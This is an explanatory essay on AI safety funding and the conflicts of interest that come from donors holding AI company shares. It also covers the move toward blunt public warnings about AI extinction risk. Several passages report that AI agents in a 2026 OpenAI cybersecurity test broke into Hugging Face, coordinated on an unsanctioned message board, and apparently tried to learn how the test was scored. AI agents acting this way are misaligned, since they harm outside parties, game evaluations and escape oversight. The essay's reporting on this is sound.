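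His companies have had mixed results in other lawsuits. On 15 June 2026 another federal judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). Musk had also sued Apple and OpenAI together. He settled with Apple, and in September OpenAI tried and failed to learn the terms (AppleInsider, *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI*, 2026). These disputes are between competitors and have nothing to do with his donations.

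Musk has lost faith in giving itself. In his San Francisco lectures, Thiel said he had urged Musk to withdraw from the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. In September 2026, Musk agreed with Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, that philanthropy does more harm than good. IBTimes UK's *You Are Everything That Is Wrong With Humanity* (2026) collects angry replies to Musk.

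### What the recipients still owed

Only the recipients of Bankman-Fried's money clearly had to pay any of it back, and they owed it to his creditors whether or not they agreed with his ideas. FLI says it owes Buterin nothing, and he apparently agrees, since he has not asked for money back and complains only that people hold him responsible. Thiel has made no claim on MIRI. Courts have not yet settled whether OpenAI ever owed Musk, or the public, a duty that came with his money.

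Donors can keep some influence over a gift by paying in yearly instalments, as Musk did with FLI in 2015, taking a seat on the board, as Holden Karnofsky did at OpenAI, or restricting in writing what the money may be used for. Buterin did none of this, and he had little chance to. He was trying to get rid of a coin that might be worthless within the week, and he expected only a small fraction of its paper value, about $25 million, to reach FLI. He therefore had little reason to negotiate the terms of what became a $500 million endowment.

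Written restrictions would have helped him, but his position might still have been weak. In the United States, the state attorney general usually enforces a charity's purposes, and a donor who sues has to show a right to do so and file in time. Organisations usually change direction gradually. FLI moved towards politics over several years, and OpenAI moved towards profit in stages, each of which it could defend as a practical necessity. A donor who waits to be sure that the mission has changed may miss the deadline for suing.

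The association lasts longer, has no deadline, and can be partly the recipient's doing. FLI has awarded PhD and postdoctoral grants called the Vitalik Buterin fellowships for years, so young researchers have his name on their CVs even though he says on X that he does not speak for FLI.

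## Can money from AI companies and their staff pay for independent scrutiny?

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund the two best-known grant programmes in AI safety, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. This gave them a financial interest in a company that their grantees study. FTX, another backer of AI safety, bought non-voting shares in Anthropic a year later. Since then Anthropic's staff have become donors, and its founders have promised far more than Tallinn or Moskovitz has given away.

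Tallinn describes his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and he thinks Moskovitz and FLI do something similar. He argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic if he had refused. He also expects his giving to be needed most if AI advances quickly, which is when shares in an AI company should be worth most. A donor whose fortune was in supermarkets would have no extra money to give then.

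Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, declined to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans and worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn admits that he hesitated over signalling approval, which he discussed at the time with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. He also thinks it plausible that having investors known to care about safety helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. For independent scrutiny, however, Dai's worry about bias is more serious, because donors can't easily tell how much a rising share price has made them less critical.

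### The staff become donors

Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values the Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth at $112 billion, which implies that together they own about $140 billion. As the title suggests, the founders can revoke the pledge. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts at up to three to one, so an engineer's $1 million gift can bring charities up to $4 million.

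In October 2026 Anthropic announced a fund of its own. Under the plan in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund receives 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. This makes the fund unusually sensitive to the share price. If the company's value rose by half and the board added the 2%, the fund would own 7% of the company, and its holding would be worth 2.1 times what it was before.

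Anthropic owns the fund outright and has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political gifts. The company says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic keeps its safety research in-house. So far there is little reason to expect much of this money to reach outside examiners.

Nearly all of the founders' and employees' wealth is still in shares. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, at $83 a share. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) reports that the company was then worth $1.5 trillion. The offering raised more than $81 billion, but Anthropic itself sold almost 98% of the shares. Existing shareholders sold the rest, fewer than 24 million shares, for just under $2 billion.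 Other shareholders who want to give away cash must sell on the open market, and insiders usually have to wait some months after a listing to do so.

OpenAI's staff and investors will wait longer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it expected.

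### Forty billion dollars a year, with conditions

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that AI wealth could add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. At the time, Silicon Valley still expected both listings in 2026. Berger was relying on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the two listings would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spend a tenth of that each year, the total is $37 billion.

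Only one of the companies has listed, and the other numbers could still shrink. Share prices may fall, and donors may keep what they have pledged or spend it slowly. US law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5% of their assets a year, and at that rate Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce $18.5 billion a year. Berger presented the figure as the result of someone else's model and said he had "basically no idea" what the future would bring, because Anthropic's donors will each decide for themselves.

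The $40 billion would also have to cover every cause that newly rich engineers care about, including universities and hospitals. But AI safety is such a small field that a small fraction of the money would transform it. One percent would be $400 million, more than Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2025.

Some new money is already arriving. Cari Tuna said in a conversation for Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that donors other than her and Moskovitz are joining Coefficient "all the time". The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and will probably give around $250 million in 2026. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's work on the safety of AI models.

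### What a bad report would cost the donors

A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price reduces the value of the founders' pledge by about $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026. If a safety group that depends on such donations finds a serious fault in one of Anthropic's models and publishes it, the group may make its donors poorer and reduce the money available for its next grant. Its staff can see this without anyone asking them to keep quiet. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, writes that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", comparing it to a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else.

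Some effective altruists compare the arrangement to a drug company that pays the institute testing its drugs. Even honest scientists will find it harder to report that a drug doesn't work if their institute depends on the company's money. The comparison fits a company that hires its own evaluators better than it fits most giving by AI staff. An engineer who donates through Coefficient usually has no say over which group receives the money, and a single safety report is unlikely to move the share price as much as the company's sales do. The comparison fits the founders' giving more closely, because they run the company and a few of them could supply a large part of the field's budget.

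The conflict of interest can also favor criticism of a rival company. Someone who owns Anthropic shares may be pleased to read that OpenAI's models are dangerous, as long as the news doesn't frighten investors away from AI altogether.

Even honest donors could leave investigators short of money. If a serious accident made AI shares collapse, donors would have less to give just when investigators had the most to do.

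### Redwood and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Redwood Research was one of two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach, according to Smith's interview with Berger.

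Redwood already had the staff for the job because philanthropic money had paid for them. Coefficient Giving helped it get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025, eight months before the break-in, so that grant can't have depended on what Redwood found. Berger thinks groups like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Governments have set up AI safety institutes, but he says they have had trouble keeping staff. He also expects regulators to one day hire people trained with philanthropic support.

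In this case the financial interests, if they mattered at all, favoured a harsh report. Coefficient's main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Holden Karnofsky, who built up Coefficient's work on AI, married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. OpenAI chose Redwood despite these reasons to distrust it.

That choice suggests that OpenAI respected Redwood's competence. But a company that picks its own examiner can pick one it expects to be gentle, and it controls much of what the examiner sees. Grants can't fix either problem. Redwood relied on OpenAI for access, though not for income, and any evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

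An investigation of a serious breach at Anthropic would be a much harder test of Redwood's independence from its funder. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacks the personal stakes others have in the rivalry between the two companies. Coefficient makes its own decisions, and its interests overlap with those of the OpenAI Foundation, which hired one of Berger's colleagues to run its work on disease. But Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, describes close ties between Coefficient and top AI executives, especially at Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff come to make up a large share of Coefficient's donors, its grantees will need stronger evidence of its independence than Berger's statement.

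### "Not a safe AI company"

Some grantees have already criticised Anthropic bluntly. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

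*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the charges in more detail. The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages and has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. It also says that in February Anthropic dropped promises to pause development unilaterally, which had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models.

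The Center for AI Safety says in a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it "joined" a coalition. But in the center's own newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write that the center led the statement, which had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

Two of the signers depend on donors who were among Anthropic's first investors. Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, which received Coefficient's largest grant, and Nate Soares is president of MIRI, which Tallinn's fund supports. By signing, both men publicly called Anthropic unsafe just before its IPO. The leaders of FLI also signed, but they risked less because FLI is funded from its reserves.

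Irving and Soares show that people can take this money and still attack Anthropic, but we can't tell from their cases how many others would like to and hold back. None of the about 90 signatories named on the statement's website gives Redwood, METR, Epoch AI or Coefficient as an affiliation. Perhaps some people at these organisations were nervous about their funders, or about losing access to Anthropic's models. But plenty of safety researchers think the world is better off with Anthropic among the leading companies, and they would have refused to sign no matter who paid them.

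The critics have interests too. Igor Babuschkin, who signed, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which promotes models that anyone can download, while Anthropic keeps its own closed. Guillaume Verdon, another signatory, wants AI developed as fast as possible and presumably isn't asking Anthropic to slow down. Readers have to check the charges themselves. The easiest to check is the one about the promises to pause, because readers can compare the old policy with the new one.

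Anthropic had already answered a similar attack in September, after its researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's benefits and risks. The company cited its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when to slow down or add safeguards. The tests are a reasonable defence because they can reveal a dangerous model before its release, but the policy is a weaker one because the Center for AI Safety says Anthropic watered it down.

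### Political money

Employees of AI companies and safety groups also fund political campaigns. Curi reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races in the 2026 election cycle by mid-October. The donors included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers, had raised $11.7 million for an advocacy nonprofit and a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

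The donors told Curi that they cared less about party or particular policies than about stopping the industry from frightening candidates into silence. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and gave to both parties, didn't want a repeat of 2024, when he thought the crypto industry's money had too much influence over what candidates were willing to say. Some Democrats object that Guardrails has spent money opposing candidates from their party, and they fear it could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI.

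Staff have also influenced their leaders' donations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, an industry super PAC, partly because of a revolt inside the company. The revolt is better evidence of employees' independence than their own donations are, because they were opposing someone with power over their careers.

Political giving is awkward for people whose job is to examine AI companies. Bhatt is entitled to support whichever candidates he likes, but Redwood's reports will be most useful if politicians of every kind trust them. A candidate who loses to an opponent backed by AI safety donors has a reason to distrust the reports.

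Anthropic itself makes political gifts to Public First Action, a group that works with both parties. Anthropic says the policies it supports would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours", and some of them clearly would. Public First Action wants AI companies to show how they manage risks, and it opposes overriding state AI laws unless Congress passes something stronger. But in a separate explanation of its support, Anthropic also calls for tighter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and for action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on another company's outputs. Those measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. They may still be good policy, but Anthropic is paying for scrutiny on terms it has chosen.

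### Leaving the companies

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal on 8 October 2026 titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Employees who take his advice can criticise their former employers more freely, but any who still own shares continue to profit when the price rises. Their departure would also remove the people best placed to object from inside, as OpenAI's staff did over Brockman's donation.

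One Anthropic employee has tried to deal with the problem while staying at the company. Before joining, the employee listed some reasons to quit, and added others as new issues arose. The list includes a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The employee also resolved not to count salary or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. Pledged donations can tempt someone more than salary if they believe the money will save lives. But the employee alone decides whether Anthropic has done something on the list. Another participant in the discussion asked whether the policy's latest revision had already violated its spirit, and if not, what would.

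### Selling, giving away and pooling

An investor can remove the conflict of interest by selling. The FTX estate has had no financial stake in Anthropic's reputation since it sold its shares in 2024, but those shares would be worth many times as much today. A donor who sold at the same time would have had far less to spend on safety in 2026, which Tallinn's strategy is meant to avoid.

A donor can instead put the shares into a nonprofit, as Moskovitz reportedly did in 2025 with an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million. The donor then has no personal profit to protect, but the nonprofit's budget still rises and falls with the value of the shares. Established foundations have taken on the same problem voluntarily. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* describes how the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation came to own parts of the company, although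 both rarely invest directly in a single business. One of the investors said that foundations like theirs bring "the objective viewpoint". They may well be more patient than a hedge fund, but owning the shares makes them less objective than they were.

Grantees often try to protect their independence by taking money from several donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), for example, announces funding for a safety research group from multiple sources. But two of the main ones, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both rely on early investors in Anthropic.

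Companies can also fund researchers through a public body. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, set up the Alignment Project, which has raised £27 million and made its first 60 grants. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI all support it, alongside governments and charities. OpenAI's share is $7.5 million, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. A company that pays into a common fund has less chance to reward a friendly researcher. But the project pays for research into making AI systems safe, which the companies can use themselves. They have much less reason to volunteer money for investigations of their own conduct.

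Governments have addressed this problem in other industries by making the payments compulsory. Fees from drug companies cover a large part of the budget of the US Food and Drug Administration, which can refuse to approve their drugs. Critics say the fees have made the agency too friendly to the industry, but a company can't cancel its fee because it dislikes a decision. Anthropic's founders can cancel their pledge, and OpenAI doesn't have to invite Redwood back.

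## Why did part of the community turn to blunt warnings after 2023?

Only governments could compel AI companies to pay for independent scrutiny, yet for most of its history the AI safety community said little to voters or politicians. This changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Over the next three and a half years, campaigners, then researchers, and finally the heads of the companies warned the public about AI in the kind of language Holden Karnofsky had once hoped to avoid.

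### Three appeals in the spring of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4 came out. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the companies would not act quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

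The dangers listed in FLI's letter ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but the letter did not use the word "extinction". In the notes, FLI cited Nick Bostrom alongside Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, two critics of language models who care mainly about the harm AI does now. Bender and Gebru promptly objected to the letter.

Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, among them Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total eventually reached 31,810. But the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, who could have ordered a pause, did not sign, and none of their companies paused.

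Eliezer Yudkowsky also refused to sign, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. In an article that TIME published on 29 March, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI in anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Engineers normally learn from their failures, he argued, but people who got such a system wrong the first time would not be alive to try again. He thought the necessary research could easily take 30 years, so a six-month pause would hardly help. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and a ceiling on computing power that would fall over time. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even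 at some risk of nuclear war.

Many readers focused on the proposed airstrike. Yudkowsky spent the next two days explaining that he meant allied countries should destroy the data centre by conventional means, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force and that critics were punishing him for saying so openly. He had a point, since any treaty on a dangerous technology needs some way to deal with a country that ignores it. He cited Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. He conceded that attacking a country that had never signed the agreement would be extraordinary, and he did not expect governments to adopt his plan.

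Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a statement consisting of a single 22-word sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the center wanted the number of concerned experts to be common knowledge. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, pointed out that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 either.

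Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed deep learning. They could do so easily because signing committed them to nothing in particular, and a company head who signed could still approve a larger training run. The Center for AI Safety used the word "extinction", which FLI had avoided, but did not attach a demand like FLI's, which was specific and expensive. The heads of the leading companies were evidently willing to talk about extinction in public as long as they did not have to stop their work.

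### MIRI turns to politics

In early 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research. Its communications manager then explained that MIRI aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI still wanted humanity to build smarter-than-human machines one day, once somebody knew how to do it safely. In the meantime it made a smaller request, that governments and laboratories set up an "off-switch", meaning the controls they would need to halt dangerous development if they later decided to.

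Several people had told the manager that MIRI should be more diplomatic. The manager rejected this advice, partly because many other organisations already specialised in compromise, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a "watered-down version". The manager also thought that audiences had grown numb to political performance, and that politicians would never pass measures this drastic unless they understood that their own children might otherwise die.

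MIRI accepted that officials might ignore it or stop inviting it for a while. It did not expect to convince most AI experts, and did not think it had to. This was a sharp break with 2015 and 2016, when FLI and Karnofsky had treated the respect of leading researchers as the most important thing to keep. MIRI still planned to argue with technical audiences, because only they could hold it to a high standard. It left protests to others and hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky.

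MIRI was in a financial position to risk losing some allies. It had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and after large gifts in 2020 and 2021 it had not needed to run a formal fundraiser since 2019. A group that had to renew a grant every year might have listened more to the advice about diplomacy.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

As part of the plan, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a short book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025, and it became a New York Times bestseller. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system's outputs score well, and nobody chooses the goals it ends up with. They compare this to evolution, which favored ancestors who found energy-rich food and left us with a taste for sweetness that we now satisfy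 with sweeteners containing almost no energy. They expect that a superintelligence would likewise have goals that matched its makers' intentions only in the conditions of its training. To pursue those goals, it would need resources that people were using, and there would be no second attempt.

The authors want a treaty that puts advanced chips under international monitoring. They suggest a very low limit, perhaps eight of the best chips of 2024, because nobody knows how much computing power is safe.

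Several people who have worked on AI risk for years thought the book overclaimed. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, called its first two parts the best available explanation of the basic danger for a general audience. But he thought the last part was bad, and the book did not persuade him of its main claim because it left out counterarguments he considers crucial. Redwood's work on AI control rests on the hope that people can get useful safety research out of models they do not fully trust, which would give them more than one attempt.

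William MacAskill, the philosopher who had advised the FTX Future Fund, was more disappointed. He objected that Yudkowsky and Soares slide from "developers will align AI imperfectly" to "AI will kill everyone", though many imperfectly aligned systems would not kill everyone. He also thought evolution was a poor analogy because developers, unlike evolution, can test a system, look inside it and change its training. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the argument depends on a very sudden leap in AI's abilities, an assumption Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend.

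These critics mostly disagree with the authors about whether weaker systems can teach people what they need to know about stronger ones. If progress is gradual, researchers can watch small failures and correct them. If it is abrupt, or if a capable system behaves well until it no longer has to, the small failures may be misleading. Neither possibility justifies the certainty of the title, which would be warranted only if every step of the argument held. But the critics' view also depends on there being enough time between the instructive failures and the fatal one.

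Shlegeris recommended the book to general readers anyway because he thought it explained the problem well. That is understandable, but it meant a careful researcher was recommending a book whose title he did not believe, which fell short of the candour MIRI had in mind.

### A ban with conditions

In October 2025, FLI published a new, much shorter statement that called for a longer-lasting restriction. Its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. According to Gizmodo, the dangers they list range from "human economic obsolescence" and lost civil liberties to "potential human extinction".

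The Future of Life Institute counts 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter received. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) led with the famous names, but the signatories' political range was at least as unusual. They included Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

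In 2023 FLI asked companies to put off their next models for six months. In 2025 it asked for an indefinite ban on something that no company had yet built. People could sign without objecting to the chatbots they already used, which probably helped attract signatures. A regulator would find such a ban harder to apply, because developers may not know in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence. Yudkowsky had warned in 2023 that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. The two conditions for lifting the ban are also vague, and the signatories did not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

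### For and against bluntness

MIRI's complaint that colleagues say less in public than they believe is serious. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about AI researchers in his 2023 article, writing that many expected a catastrophe and that more dared to say so in private than in public. Reticence also makes people harder to trust. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI. He said an outsider could hardly know how far to believe the community's stated motives when they so often led to the same results as "deliberate power-seeking".

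But candour only shows the public what a speaker believes. Shlegeris and MacAskill are candid too, and they think Yudkowsky is too sure of himself. If everyone in the community said what they thought, people would hear odds of catastrophe ranging from a few per cent to nearly a hundred. That range would confuse them, though hearing it would probably do them good. The argument for candour therefore supports publishing the community's disagreements more than it supports MIRI's single message.

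Urgency is a stronger argument for blunt warnings. Karnofsky's patient approach made sense if dangerous systems were decades away, because a field that spent ten years earning respect would still have time to use it. Someone who expects those systems within a few years has little reason to spend years building credibility first.

The obvious risk of blunt warnings is a false alarm. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei criticized the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for demanding extreme measures without enough evidence, in language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and he thought the backlash was predictable. His side can point to the pause letter, since companies have trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4 and no global catastrophe has followed. The signatories could answer that they never said when one would happen. That is true, but warnings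 without dates are hard to test, so people are entitled to discount them a little. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the remedy. If FLI's signatories were wrong, a six-month delay would have done little harm, but if Yudkowsky is wrong, his remedy could delay medical progress by decades or start a war.

Private persuasion had a poor record by 2026. Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board had no clear effect on how the company behaved, and Anthropic, which safety-minded people had founded and financed, had dropped its promises to pause unilaterally. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress would deal with AI one way or another and that whoever brought organised supporters would shape the result. If the AI safety community avoided politics, he said, "its concerns will be left out".

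Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks the community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and he worries that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also expects campaigners to keep adding popular causes, such as opposition to data centres, until they stop campaigning about extinction.

Blunt speech quickly became a liability for the Center for AI Safety. It hired John Sherman, a former television producer whom Yudkowsky's article had converted, to run its public engagement. A little over two weeks later it parted with him, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the labs down. The center had good reason to be strict, and the attack on Altman's house in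 April 2026 made such remarks look even worse.

Blunt warnings do not put off every politician, though. In February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders visited MIRI's offices to talk to Yudkowsky and Soares. Sanders already distrusted billionaires and their companies, so MIRI did not have to win over an opponent. Officials who work closely with the AI industry would be a better test of whether bluntness puts politicians off.

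MIRI also hopes to change what politicians can discuss. It wrote that it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of positions a politician can safely hold at a given time, rather than shift it. A senator who proposes compulsory safety audits looks moderate beside people who want a worldwide shutdown, but opponents can also attack the audits as the first step towards that shutdown. Polarisation would make this attack more effective, because each party would then judge a proposal by who else supported it. So far the warnings have not divided Americans neatly by party, as the signatures of Bannon and Rice suggest, but it is much easier to agree on a statement of principle than on a bill.

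### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also said his colleagues saw the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

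He left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This answers the common suspicion that employees talk up the danger to make their product sound impressive, though he could still be mistaken.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that progress toward one was not clearly on track. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

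People had heard most of this before. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post, which drew more than 100 million views in days, to earlier resignations. Jan Leike, who was much more senior, drew 6.1 million views with a similar complaint about safety when he left OpenAI in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma drew about 1 million when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Hinton had left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger.

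Lichtenberg suggests that public opinion had changed more than the argument. Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September more than 70% of Americans opposed having one nearby. Many people were therefore already angry with the industry when Coxon called it reckless. Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so we can't judge whether Coxon was right from the size of his audience. On this account, MIRI also deserves only limited credit for the wider debate, since anger about electricity bills may have caused much of it.

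Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", while Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. Both saw the risk as serious, but Cruz has usually favoured light regulation of AI, and his remark did not commit him to supporting Sanders' bill.

Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon's post left readers anxious without telling them what to do. The criticism was fair, but Yudkowsky's experience shows why someone might leave out that advice. He described a remedy in detail in 2023, and readers argued about airstrikes for days.

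### The company heads call for a slower pace

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, a smaller change of position than it appeared. In June, as Semafor reported, Anthropic had already argued that the world should have a way to slow or temporarily halt the development of the most advanced AI. In July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" that development.

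In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. They did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

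He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and immediately committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China.

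Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying them for dangerous behaviour would have been like doing psychological experiments on bacteria, whereas today's models give researchers plenty to study. This is a good argument about laboratory research, but FLI's signatories also wanted outside experts to audit the companies, and governments to build new regulators and a way to track computing power. None of that required a deceptive model to examine, and much of it would have been useful in July 2026. Amodei's embedded evaluators resemble the independent oversight the letter called for.

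Amodei's remedy still differs from FLI's. Pacing means giving companies time to make models safe and outsiders time to confirm it, while training continues. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because Amodei believes people can build it safely. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments and audits, and set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

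Some critics accepted the warning but distrusted the people giving it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that supervisors can sit inside banks only because governments require it, and that evaluators who share an office with far better-paid Anthropic staff will sooner or later apply to join them. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, was harsher in the group's *Statement* (2026), saying that nobody should trust "self-interested billionaires" to regulate themselves, but that people should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous.

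Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to keep building AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that laboratories would agree on the limits together and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

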